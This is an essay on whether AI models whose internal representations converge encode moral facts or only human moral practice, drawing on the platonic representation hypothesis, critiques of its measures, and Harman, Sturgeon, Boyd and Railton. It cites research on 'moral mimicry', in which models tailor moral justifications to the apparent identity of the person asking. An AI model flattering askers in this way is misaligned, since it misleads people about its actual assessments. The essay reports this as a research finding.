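# Do converged AI models represent moral facts, or only human moral practice?

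## What models are said to converge on, and two things a moral representation could be about

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and they constantly judge one another's conduct in it, so a network that predicts it well also learns a great deal about which acts people call wrong. Since 2024, some machine learning researchers have also claimed that as different networks improve, they encode their inputs in increasingly similar ways and converge on a model of reality. The reality behind the data certainly includes people's moral opinions. Philosophers have long disputed whether it also includes moral facts that those opinions can get right or wrong.

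Suppose a landlord invents damage to a flat and keeps the departing tenant's deposit, and a model asked to rate the act outputs "wrong". To produce that answer, the model computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, that differs systematically from the one it computes for a landlord who returns the money. The difference might encode either that people judge the act wrong or that the act is wrong. We cannot tell which from the output, because nearly everybody condemns the act and, if anything is wrong, this presumably is.

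Two functions distinguish what a moral representation could be about. The judgment function, g, takes a situation and a community and returns what that community judges about the situation. It describes moral practice, meaning what people judge, say and do about right and wrong. The moral function, f, takes only the situation and returns its actual moral status, if it has one. It describes moral facts, meaning something's being right or wrong whether or not anyone judges it so. For slavery, for example, g returns "permissible" for the planters of colonial Virginia and "wrong" for nearly every community today, while f, if there is such a function, returns the same answer for both. Local customs are part of the situation, so f can give different answers in different places, but its answer doesn't depend on who is judging. A model that encodes only g could still answer moral questions fluently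 by using the community the asker seems to belong to.

Philosophers disagree about whether f exists and what sort of thing it would be. Moral naturalists hold that moral facts exist and are natural facts, open to empirical study. Moral non-naturalists hold that moral facts exist but are not natural facts and cause nothing. Moral anti-realists hold that there are no moral facts independent of what people judge, so f is either empty or built out of g.

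In machine learning, a "representation" is a vector that encodes an input, while in philosophy it is a state that is about something, called its content, and can be wrong about it. Models have vectors for moral sentences, and the dispute is over the content of those vectors. Researchers often look for a property in them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. A probe that scores well on moral examples shows that the activations carry information that predicts the labels. Because people supply the labels, the score alone does not show whether the probe has found f or g.

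### The platonic representation hypothesis

The claim about convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models recover increasingly accurate representations of the world outside.

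Two networks' vectors have different lengths and different axes, so we cannot compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared similarity structures, meaning which inputs each model places close together. Their measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is the average fraction of an item's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models (k was 10 in the language and vision comparison). A score of 1 means every item has the same neighbours in both. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave Wikipedia images to the first and the images' captions to the second, then checked whether images that were neighbours in the vision model had captions that were neighbours in the language model.

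"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" found that among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks had similar representations, while the weak models' representations varied more. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often it and the vision models placed the same items near one another. The paper gives three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

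None of that says what the endpoint is. For this they gave a derivation in a deliberately simplified world:

1. The world is a sequence of discrete events, drawn from an unknown distribution P(Z). Knowing P(Z) would be a world model in their sense, since it would support predictions about the events that cause our observations.

2. An observation function turns each event into something measurable, such as pixels or words. It is deterministic and one-to-one: each event gives exactly one observation, and each observation identifies exactly one event.

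3. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments, others from moments drawn independently. The learner has to tell the two kinds apart, and it does so by assigning each observation x a vector h(x) and scoring a pair by the dot product of its vectors.

4. The best possible score is the log odds that the pair came from nearby moments. Up to a constant c, this equals the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two observations:

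   PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ]

   h(a) · h(b) = PMI(a, b) + c

   Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur within the same window of time.

5. One-to-one functions preserve probabilities. Photographs of two events therefore co-occur exactly as often as sentences about them, the PMI values are the same in both modalities, and a vision learner and a language learner with enough data end up with the same similarities.

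PMI measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. If each occurs in 10% of windows, they would occur together in 1% by chance. If they occur together in 4%, the PMI is log 4, about 1.39; if they do so in 1%, it is zero. So the converged representation in this world is a table of which events tend to occur together. The result requires a mild smoothness condition and covers one family of contrastive learners. Huh and colleagues cited other work suggesting that networks that predict text also learn co-occurrence.

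The hypothesis was tested on real data using colour. Earlier work had found that the distances between colour words in language models closely follow the distances people perceive between the colours. Huh and colleagues reproduced this, then built a second set of colour representations from how often colours occur together in photographs. Both sets roughly matched the arrangement of CIELAB, a standard colour space laid out to match human perception. This supports the hypothesis, because the photographs carry information about colour that does not depend on what anyone says about it. The result is also slightly odd, because both sets reflect the layout of human colour perception, which is a fact about perceivers as much as about surfaces.

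### Limits that bear on morality

Huh and colleagues found that alignment between language and vision models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that its proof holds strictly only for one-to-one observations. When inputs share only some of their information, as a photograph and its caption do, the paper suggests that their representations can align only as far as that shared information allows. In a preliminary test, denser captions did give higher alignment. Abstract concepts are harder still. A reviewer asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and the paper accepts that the hypothesis needs a more nuanced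 version for such cases. Moral vocabulary is also abstract, and it breaks the one-to-one assumption in both directions. Writers call thousands of different acts "wrong", and one writer may call an act "wrong" while another calls the same act "fair enough".

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, raise a related objection, that plenty of writing does not encode observations of the world. They accept that separately trained models share structure, but note that this does not entail three claims that tend to accompany it: that the shared structure is growing, that it is accurate, and that it captures what is fundamental in reality. Their example is the word "dragon", whose vector in an English model sits near those for "serpent" and "monster", as its Portuguese counterpart does in a Portuguese model. The models agree closely even though dragons do not exist.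 An anti-realist could think of "wrong" in the same way, though the example shows only that this is possible.

A remark about bias in the 2024 paper also matters for morality. Huh and colleagues infer that if models converge on an accurate model of the process behind the data, larger models should amplify bias less, but "the model's biases will more accurately reflect the data's biases". They did not test this. Applied to moral opinion, it means that a better model of a prejudiced corpus would reproduce the prejudice at the strength it has in the corpus, as we would expect of a model that had learned g.

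The other is a footnote, where they note that an "event" in the derivation can be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. Some scholars read Plato's allegory as rejecting any true state of the world, and on that reading the joint distribution of the observations is the platonic reality. A text model that converged on reality in this thin sense would accurately represent what people write and when, but the definition would not require it to encode anything beyond the writing.

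### How much convergence there is

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) later revised the evidence by identifying two ways similarity scores rise without any real similarity. The first is width. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities at once, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), give positive scores even to unrelated random vectors, and the scores grow with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and keep the highest score, which tends to rise by chance as the number of comparisons grows. Capable models tend to be both wide and deep, so both effects tend to raise their scores.

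Their remedy, null calibration, finds out what luck would produce. Shuffle the pairing, so that each image goes with a random caption, and recompute the entire statistic, including the search for the best layer. Do this many times. The score that only a small share of shuffles exceed, typically 5%, becomes the new zero, τ, and the calibrated score is

s_cal = max( (s_obs − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

where s_obs is the raw score and s_max the highest possible one. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 and a maximum of 1 shrinks to 0.125.

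Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia items. The correlation between CKA and language-model capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language models became more capable, the paired models agreed more on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They described it as refining the platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it, since agreement on all distances would guarantee agreement on neighbours, but not the reverse.

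Even the neighbour evidence depends on the test set. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, and overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models can agree in a small pool because nothing closer is available. With more candidates, a vision model may match a photograph of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with captions about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse categories but little fine structure. They also found that the link between capability and alignment levelled off for recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) recovered the link by using cleaner and more informative captions. General-knowledge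 scores then had a correlation of 0.66 with alignment, and overlap between image and text models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same modality.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank measures of convergence by strength and argue that Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues reach conflicting conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. The platonic claim amounts to agreement on all distances, the strongest test, but the evidence for it came from neighbour overlap, one of the weakest. Ten neighbours in a pool of millions cover much shorter distances than ten in a pool of a thousand, so the collapse Koepke and colleagues found is at least partly a result of measuring at a finer scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had reported global convergence in minimum spanning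 trees, each the shortest set of links that connects every item. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models share in such trees just join nearest neighbours.

They also dispute the calibration result. When researchers calibrate the best match over all layers, the highest chance score at any layer sets the threshold, and that score can grow faster than the real one. Across the LLaMA-1 family, this turned a size trend of 0.68 into −0.85. At a fixed middle or final layer, however, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four model families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That caution seems right, because their own numbers are fragile. Two of the families had only three model sizes, and in another, changing the preprocessing flipped the middle-layer CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00.

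### Moral judgments as part of what models model

For morality, the source of the similarity matters more than its exact size. Some of it may come from shared architecture and have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports higher CKA between untrained language models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612), which points to this explanation, although CKA is also the measure most exposed to the width effect. Some of the similarity may come from the corpus. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models. Words on related topics clustered reliably in three of them, but true synonyms in different wording did so in only one. The researchers read this as closer to shared statistics of the training data than to a common abstraction, but call the question unsettled. Some of the similarity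 may also reflect hidden structure in whatever produced the data. In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of artificial languages with the same abstract grammar and different surface rules, then trained separate networks on each. The networks' middle layers came to resemble each other because predicting the next symbol required inferring the abstract levels that the two languages shared.

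This last result is the most suggestive one for moral text, where the hidden structure includes people who act, people who form views of those acts, and people who write the views down. All of this belongs to the data-generating process, meaning everything in the world that causes the training data to be as it is. In the idealised world of the 2024 paper, the landlord's keeping the deposit, the tenant's complaint, and the neighbour's remark that it is a disgrace are all events. They occur together far more often than they would by chance, so their PMI is high, and a learner that converges on PMI will place descriptions of the fraud close to expressions of condemnation. A learner that does this accurately across many situations and many kinds of speaker has learned a good deal of g.

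Two philosophers could accept the same complete record of events, including people's verdicts, and still disagree about f. One thinks that the landlord's act is wrong because of the harm it does. The other thinks that nothing is wrong, and that people merely disapprove of things. Both would compute the same PMI table from the record, so a model that matched the table perfectly would be consistent with both views, as would ten models that all matched it.

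A converged model could still represent moral facts. If wrongness is a natural property and one of the causes of what people write, a sufficiently good model might have to encode it to predict well. If moral facts cause nothing, it is much harder to see how a model could come to represent them this way. Direct studies of moral representations also start from human judgment. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, checks its moral concept vectors against Reddit posts that people had labelled. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that showing models converge on similar internal structures is not enough to establish what those structures represent. All of these models learn to predict a process that includes people's moral judgments, so they would converge on those judgments whether or not there were moral facts behind them.

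## The view that a converged model learns moral practice and nothing more

On this view, a model learns what people judge because this helps it predict text, but learning whether those judgments are correct would not help it further. Anti-realists can accept this, and so can realists who think that moral facts don't affect what people write. The best argument for the view adapts one that the philosopher Gilbert Harman made about people in *Ethics and observation*, chapter 1 of *The Nature of Morality* (1977).

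### Harman's argument

Harman compares two thoughts. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." An onlooker rounds a corner, sees children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and thinks that this is wrong. Harman counts both thoughts as observations, because each follows directly from seeing, without conscious reasoning. He accepts that both depend on theory, since the physicist needs some idea of what protons are and the onlooker needs concepts of cats, burning and cruelty.

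He even allows that moral reactions can test moral principles. The principle that we should always save five people rather than one seems to give the right answer when an emergency doctor can save either five accident victims or the one who is most badly hurt, but the wrong answer when a doctor could save five patients by killing a healthy one and sharing out his organs. Our reaction to the second case counts against the principle.

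Harman argues that physics and ethics differ in what we must assume to explain an observation. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that a proton passed through the chamber and caused the trail. If the physicist's training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, it would be no evidence for protons. To explain the onlooker's thought, we need to assume that children are burning a cat, that she sees them, and that her upbringing gave her a certain moral sensibility. The assumption that the act is wrong seems irrelevant, since with the same upbringing she would have had the same thought whether or not the act was wrong.

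Harman notes that an "observation" can be what the onlooker observes, namely that the act is wrong, or the event of her thinking so. A principle against needless suffering might explain why the act is wrong, but it does not seem to explain why she thinks it is. Harman also considers the case in which the children burn the cat because it is wrong, and replies that their belief that it is wrong explains what they do.

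His case would be stronger if attitudes to cruelty varied between cultures, and lecture notes from Pomona College give some evidence that they do. In a letter of about 1645, a writer on the besieged side in the English Civil War describes how the defenders tied lit matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and drove them at the besieging army. He calls this "recreation". The notes include the caveat that the defenders may have enjoyed the enemy's panic more than the animals' suffering. Still, similar acts drew very different reactions, as we would expect if upbringing explains the reactions.

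### From explanation to prediction

Harman was asking what could be evidence for moral facts. A language model in training has a related problem, since it has to find whatever variables help to predict the next word. His argument carries over if we write down what the words depend on:

- N is the natural facts of a situation: who did what to whom, and with what results.
- C is the culture of the people judging it, including their upbringing and principles.
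- J is the judgment they reach.
- T is the verdict they write down.
- M is the moral status of the act, if it has one.

On Harman's picture, the arrows of influence run like this:

N, C → J → T

N → M

Moral status depends on the facts of the case, so an arrow runs from N to M, but none runs from M to anything else. J therefore screens off M from T, so once we know the judgment, knowing the moral status does not help us predict the verdict.

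P(T | J, M) = P(T | J)

Suppose writers who think an act is wrong use a word of condemnation 90% of the time. Learning whether the act really was wrong would not change that figure, because the writers could rely only on their own judgment.

Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The lowest average penalty any model can reach, given a set of variables, is the conditional entropy H of the text given those variables. The value of knowing M is therefore the amount by which it lowers that minimum:

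H(T | J) − H(T | J, M) = I(T; M | J) = 0

The middle term is the mutual information between verdict and moral status, given the judgment. In the example, the lowest achievable loss in predicting whether a disapproving writer condemns is 0.325 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), with or without M. In real text the facts also affect the wording directly, because writers describe acts as well as judge them. The model then needs N alongside J, but M still adds nothing as long as it has no direct effect on the text.

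In physics, by contrast, an observation can contradict the observer's theory. The notes from Pomona College include Ernest Rutherford's recollection of an experiment that fired alpha particles at thin metal. He did not believe that any would bounce back, because they were heavy and very fast. When his colleague Hans Geiger reported that some had, Rutherford concluded that the atom has a minute, massive nucleus. A variable for the nucleus would have helped a model predict what physicists wrote next, and the model could not have derived it from their earlier beliefs. If Harman is right, an act's wrongness never causes anyone to judge it contrary to their upbringing in this way, so a variable for wrongness would not similarly help a model predict moral writing.

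### An example with co-occurrence

We can see the same result in pointwise mutual information, the quantity that the idealised learner of Huh and colleagues converges on. Take an invented corpus of 1,000 text windows from a period when most people accepted the caning of schoolchildren. Caning appears in 50 windows, the word "wrong" in 100, and both in 5. By chance we would expect both in 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5 windows, so

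PMI = ln [ 0.005 / (0.05 × 0.1) ] = ln 1 = 0

Two generations later, in another 1,000 windows, caning and "wrong" are each as common as before, but they now appear together in 25 windows:

PMI = ln [ 0.025 / (0.05 × 0.1) ] = ln 5 ≈ 1.61

Both numbers come only from what people wrote, so they would be the same whichever generation was right about caning.

A model trained on text from both periods learns a pooled PMI that depends on how much text survives from each. The pooled PMI is ln 3 (about 1.10) with equal amounts, and ln 4.6 (about 1.53) with nine times as much text from the later period. Whether caning a child is wrong surely does not depend on how much text survives from each period.

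Real models use far more context than two words. They can learn that the verdict depends on the date, the country and the kind of writer, but the judgment function g varies with the same things, so the extra context makes them better models of g. They also learn to write sentences such as "most people accepted it at the time, but it was wrong", because people write such sentences. A model can therefore write fluently about a gap between moral practice and moral fact by copying writers who believe the gap exists.

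### Convergence on a human record

Many networks with different designs and data may arrive at similar representations because their data are not in fact very different. This is the usual sceptical reply to the suggestion that such networks have found something more than human opinion. Web archives, Wikipedia and large photograph collections all sample what people chose to put online, and people frame their pictures and sentences by shared conventions. Networks that extract the regularities in such data should develop similar representations whether or not those regularities reflect anything beyond human habits of description. Ramidi and Scharp also raise the possibility that the structure models share might reflect the "biological, environmental, and cultural conditions" under which people produce all the data.

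A defender of the platonic hypothesis can reply that adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures to the training data would remove the human element, since the quirks of any one source should matter less. Sceptics answer that people also designed the instruments that collect these data and decided where to point them. This answer seems weak for physical things, because a satellite camera can record a coastline that nobody has ever described, and the camera's designers do not determine the coast's shape. But no comparable instrument detects wrongness. More images and scans would give a model more natural facts, and every explicit moral verdict on them would still come from people. The point about human data is therefore stronger for morality than for coastlines, though only because of the difference that Harman identified.

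Some researchers who study morality in models already describe their findings in terms of practice. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) found a direction in BERT, an early language model, that separated things to do from things not to do, and treated it as a reflection of a society's norms. The literature review in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites a study in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely, and another that found "moral mimicry", in which models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person prompting them. Both findings fit the view, since g depends on the community and f does not. But a model could encode f and still tell people what they want to hear, so mimicry doesn't settle the question. Some researchers go further and argue that when a model makes a moral prediction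 we find repugnant, we should consider whether it is evidence of values some people hold before treating it as an error to correct.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models on moral dilemmas and found that they overwhelmingly justified their answers in the language of the two highest stages on a six-stage scale of moral development. Human populations show roughly the reverse pattern, so the models did not reproduce the human mix of moral reasoning. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism" and attribute it to alignment training, the later stage that turns a model into an assistant, though they note that their evidence for this cause is correlational. If they are right, an assistant's answers are a poor guide to what the underlying model learned about moral practice, so those answers are little evidence for or against the view.

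Work on evaluation raises a similar worry. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Haas et al., 2026) distinguishes moral performance (producing acceptable answers) from moral competence (producing them for appropriate reasons). It warns of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The distinction between performance and competence differs from the one between g and f, since a model could reason consistently from stable commitments that it learned entirely from moral practice. Evaluations would not reveal this, because they mostly compare models with people. *Position* (2026) finds that the field has made most of its progress on whether models reflect human moral priorities, which is a question about g.

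### What screening off leaves open

If the screening argument proved that models have no use for moral facts, it would also prove that they have no use for protons. Once we know the physicist judged that a proton passed, knowing whether one did adds nothing to our prediction of the laboratory notes, so J screens off the proton just as it screens off M. Encoding protons is still useful to a model of physics writing, because the model isn't given J and has to predict it.

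So the important question is whether M helps to predict J. The diagram above has no arrow from M to J, but we assumed this, following Harman, without any support from the mathematics. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), Nicholas Sturgeon rejected this premise, arguing that moral facts do explain things.

The relation between M and N makes the question harder. Most philosophers accept that moral status supervenes on natural facts, which means that two situations cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral way. If one killing was wrong and another was not, there must be some further difference between them, such as that one was in self-defence and the other was part of a robbery. Moral status is therefore a function of the natural facts, while judgment is a function of the facts and the culture together:

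M = f(N)

J = g(N, C)

It follows that nobody can vary M while holding N fixed to see whether people's judgments change, and that M adds no information to a complete description of N. The second point doesn't by itself support the view, because it holds for every function of N, including useful ones. The positions and speeds of all the molecules in a gas fix its temperature, so temperature adds no information to a complete list of them. Engineers use temperature anyway, because nobody can work with the list. A neural network also has limited capacity, so it has to condense the facts of a case into a manageable number of quantities before it can predict a verdict. The open question is which functions of N are worth computing as intermediate steps, and whether these include f or only g.

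Harman considered something close to this in his discussion of colour. We could in principle explain why a thing looks green by citing only its surface, the light and the viewer's nervous system. But it is much simpler to say that it looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue, and he thinks this usefulness is a good reason to go on believing in colours. Facts about the average American citizen do not help to explain observations, but we can define them exactly in terms of facts about individual citizens. Moral facts, he argues, have neither advantage. Nobody has reduced them precisely to natural facts, and it always seems more accurate to explain someone's moral judgment by citing their moral views than by citing moral facts. He concludes that moral facts are problematic, but not that there are none. They might still turn out to consist in complicated facts about interests, roles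 and functions, just as being a good watch may consist in keeping time.

His test, applied to a network, is whether computing f makes J simpler to predict. We have some reason to expect a model to compute something like f. Suppose that forty communities each have a verdict on the same 1,000 acts. Storing every verdict takes 40,000 entries. If each community departs from the most common verdict on 5% of the acts, the model can instead store 1,000 common verdicts and 2,000 exceptions. Deep networks tend towards simple solutions, so a large one would probably learn the common verdicts. Like f, these would stay the same whichever community was judging.

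But the core is only the most common verdict in the data. If the forty communities make unrelated mistakes, most of them will cancel out and the core will be close to f. If the communities share a bias, such as caring less about outsiders than about their own members, the core will contain it. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports a similar objection to Delphi, an AI system trained on people's judgments to give moral verdicts. Critics said that an average of moral judgments often reflects the majority or the status quo and "is not inherently correct". An opponent of the view needs some reason to think that human moral judgments tend toward the truth. Arithmetic judgments do, since most people who write down a sum have added correctly, and some philosophers think that moral reasoning is similar.

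The case for the view is also much weaker if wrongness is a natural property. Suppose, for instance, that being wrong is the same thing as causing needless suffering. Suffering is among the best predictors of condemnation, so a good model of g would almost certainly encode it, and would thereby encode M.

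## The view that moral facts help cause moral practice, so a good model must find them

If wrongness is a natural property, it can have effects, which may include people's later judgments. Naturalist realists defended this claim against Harman, who thought we could explain moral judgments without mentioning moral facts. Nicholas Sturgeon, Richard Boyd and Peter Railton gave the main statements of the realist position in the 1980s. If they are right, the causal diagram needs an arrow out of M, and encoding M could help a model predict moral practice.

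### Sturgeon's counterfactual test

Sturgeon's "Moral Explanations" replies to Harman using a test quoted in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, then the fact would still have held if the assumption had been false, and we could have explained it just as well. Sturgeon assumes for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, then asks whether any of them are relevant by this test. One of his examples is Hitler's depravity. Sturgeon argues that if Hitler had not been depraved, he would never have ordered the Holocaust, and we would not now think him depraved. His depravity therefore seems relevant both to what he did and to what we think of him.

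In Harman's example, an onlooker sees children burning a cat and judges the act wrong. Harman thinks she would have judged it wrong even if it had not been. Sturgeon replies that, because moral facts supervene on other facts, we can't imagine that the act was not wrong without changing something else about it, for instance by supposing that the cat was a toy. If the onlooker had seen that it was a toy, she would not have condemned the children.

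Harman could insist that we hold the natural facts fixed and suppose only that our moral principles are false. The onlooker would then have made the same judgment and been mistaken. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reports Sturgeon's answer that the same problem arises in science, since a physicist with a false theory would likewise misread the trails in a cloud chamber.

But the test is too easy to pass. Suppose Harman's diagram is correct, so N affects both M and J but M affects nothing. M still cannot change unless N does, and a change in N will often change J, so the test gives the result Sturgeon wants even though M has no effect on J. People with bad principles can pass it too. An official who condemned a marriage between people of different races could say that, had the marriage not been wrong, the couple would have been of the same race and he would not have condemned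 it. *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) also discusses the test's limitations and separately argues that moral properties are indispensable in explanations.

The test also fails in the cases that matter most for telling f from g. If slavery in colonial Virginia had been less cruel, the planters would still have approved of it. A realist therefore needs to explain how moral facts could change the judgments of people who get them wrong.

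### Boyd's cluster of human goods

*How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) starts from kinds that have no strict definition. Members of a biological species share many features of anatomy and behaviour, and processes such as interbreeding keep those features together. No single feature is essential, there are borderline cases, and biologists have to find out which features and processes belong in the definition. Boyd calls such a group of features a homeostatic cluster, because having some of them makes having the others more likely or because underlying mechanisms maintain them all. He thinks health is another example.

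On his account, moral goodness is a cluster of the things that satisfy important human needs. The needs he lists are medical care, love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, artistic expression and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another. Social mechanisms such as mutual respect, political democracy and access to education also help hold them together. An action or policy is good to the extent that it fosters the goods or sustains the mechanisms.

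Boyd then argues that this cluster influences how people use the word "good". He says evolution has made us fairly good at recognising our own and others' needs, so facts about well-being affect what we praise, even though religion and class interest do too. He considers the objection that in the sixteenth century the welfare of kings, rather than of people generally, governed talk of a divine right to rule. He replies that the doctrine could only have served kings if people already associated rights with their own real needs, because otherwise claiming a right would have persuaded nobody.

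Predictive models tend to find clusters like this, because the members occur together more often than chance. A model could learn much of this one from medical records, novels and household surveys, without reading any moral verdicts. Whether the goods do cluster this closely is an empirical question. If freedom, equality and friendship often conflict, a model might find several loose clusters, none of which would be goodness. Boyd admits that he relies here on optimistic claims about human potential, and he aims only to show that moral realism is plausible.

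### Railton's account of feedback

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives two conditions that any reality must meet to explain our experience. It must exist and have its features independently of what we think (independence), and it must be able to shape our thoughts and actions (feedback). He first applies these conditions to a person's own good, which he defines roughly as what a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want.

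His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk makes him worse. Later he happens to buy some 7-Up, drinks a lot of it and recovers. After several trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he feels this way. Lonnie's real interests have changed what he wants, though he never formed a correct belief about those interests.

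Railton extends this to societies. An arrangement is morally right to the degree that it is rational from a social point of view, meaning that someone with full and vivid information who counted the interests of everyone affected equally would approve of it. If an arrangement discounts a group's interests, the group's members will tend to be dissatisfied, which creates a potential for unrest. Whether unrest breaks out depends on how strong the repression is, whether the group can organise, and whether its members believe change is possible. Unrest puts pressure on the society to give the group's interests more weight.

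This can begin before anyone judges the arrangement unjust. Railton imagines a society that discounts some people's interests, although all its members believe it to be just. He expects alienation, low morale and weakening authority to appear first, and to help explain why people later come to think the society unjust. Harman could say that a single onlooker's judgment depends only on what she sees and how she was brought up. But in Railton's society, upbringing itself changes in response to an injustice that nobody has yet recognised.

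Railton expects moral norms to be most accurate where nearly everyone has similar interests and can harm others, as with rules against violence, theft and promise-breaking, because feedback works best there. Feedback works badly where power is very unequal, so he expects slower and less stable progress on slavery, caste, the treatment of women and duties to strangers. If a model learns a common core of human verdicts, this is a reason to trust that core on theft and to doubt it on outsiders. The account therefore partly explains both why moral judgments might tend toward the truth and why they would share a bias.

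### What a model would gain

We can add time to the earlier diagram. Let M_t be the moral status of a society's arrangements at one time, U_t the unrest they provoke, and J_t and J_t+1 what people judge about them then and a generation later. On Railton's account,

M_t → U_t → J_t+1

so current judgments do not screen off the moral facts from future ones:

I(J_t+1; M_t | J_t) > 0

Suppose everyone in 200 societies accepts the existing arrangements, and in 100 of those societies the arrangements discount one group's interests. Over the next fifty years, opinion turns against the arrangements in 40 of these 100 societies and in 10 of the other 100. A model given only people's current judgments can do no better than assign every society a 25% chance of change, for an average loss of 0.562 nats. A model that can also distinguish the unjust societies can assign them 40% and the rest 10%, which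 lowers the loss to 0.499. These figures are invented, but any real difference of this kind would reward a model for tracking injustice.

Railton's examples of excluded groups who won more recognition include rebels against feudal estates and campaigners for voting rights, religious freedom and collective bargaining. To predict such changes, a model could learn separate rules for each struggle, or it could compute how far an arrangement discounts people's interests and use that one quantity for all of them. The second approach is simpler, as long as the quantity predicts about equally well in each case.

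### The abolition of slavery

Abolition is the usual test case. *Moral Explanations*, an article with the same title as Sturgeon's, cites the claim that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise as an example of a moral explanation of a historical event. Sturgeon had made a similar argument. He asked why widespread moral opposition to slavery first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and mainly in Britain, France and North America, when slavery was ancient and existed throughout the New World. He cited the answer that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was worse than earlier forms and worse than slavery in Latin America. The comparison with Latin America is doubtful, since enslaved people died faster on Brazilian sugar plantations than in North America. Boyd suggests instead that people could see how peculiar slavery was only after the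 first democracies, as social experiments, had shown what self-government was like.

Railton's account emphasizes resistance. In 1791 enslaved people in Saint-Domingue began a revolt that ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence. A large rebellion began in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and in 1833 Britain's Parliament passed an act abolishing slavery in most of the empire.

Now suppose a model in 1780 had to predict what people would write about slavery over the next century. Knowing the current verdicts would not be enough. It would need to encode something like the following:

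- how badly slavery set back the interests of enslaved people, through early death, violence, forced labour and the sale of family members
- how little law and custom counted those interests, for example in whether enslaved people could testify in court
- how able enslaved people and their allies were to organise, fight and publish
- how much force owners and governments could use, and what it cost them
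- who profited from slavery, and how easily they could have earned the money in other ways
- what each group already believed, including religious and political principles that its members had not yet applied to slaves.

The first two items together come close to what Railton means by injustice. The others seem to have determined when change came. Plantation slavery was brutally unjust from the beginning and lasted for hundreds of years, as Railton points out, so a predictor relying on injustice alone would have forecast abolition far too early. A realist can reply with another of his examples, a roof that collapses under snow because its rafters ought to have been thicker. The weather determines the date of the collapse, but the thin rafters still help explain why the roof collapsed.

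A sceptic could say that the last item explains nearly all of abolition, and that abolitionists won by applying principles their opponents already accepted. The abolition of Atlantic slavery was a single process across several countries that influenced one another, so it is hard to tell from the historical record how much each item contributed. A model trained only on text from before abolition would offer a cleaner comparison, because it could not have memorised the outcome.

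### Convergence, beauty and an artificial scientist

In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) draws a realist conclusion from convergence, though about beauty rather than morality. Rusnak used the neighbour-overlap measure of Huh and colleagues to compare how similarly several vision models represented photographs that people had rated for aesthetic quality. The models' representations were more alike for the beautiful images than for the ugly or middling ones. Rusnak concludes that beauty has a "realist basis" and does not merely reflect socially constructed values.

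He tried to rule out other explanations. One of the models had learned from images alone, and another had trained almost entirely on Chinese data. By his measure, the beautiful photographs were further from a standard set of training images than the ugly ones were. The gap also remained when he added artworks, mostly Asian, that Chinese raters had scored, and allowed only one image per object class in each group so that a narrower range of subjects among the beautiful images could not explain it.

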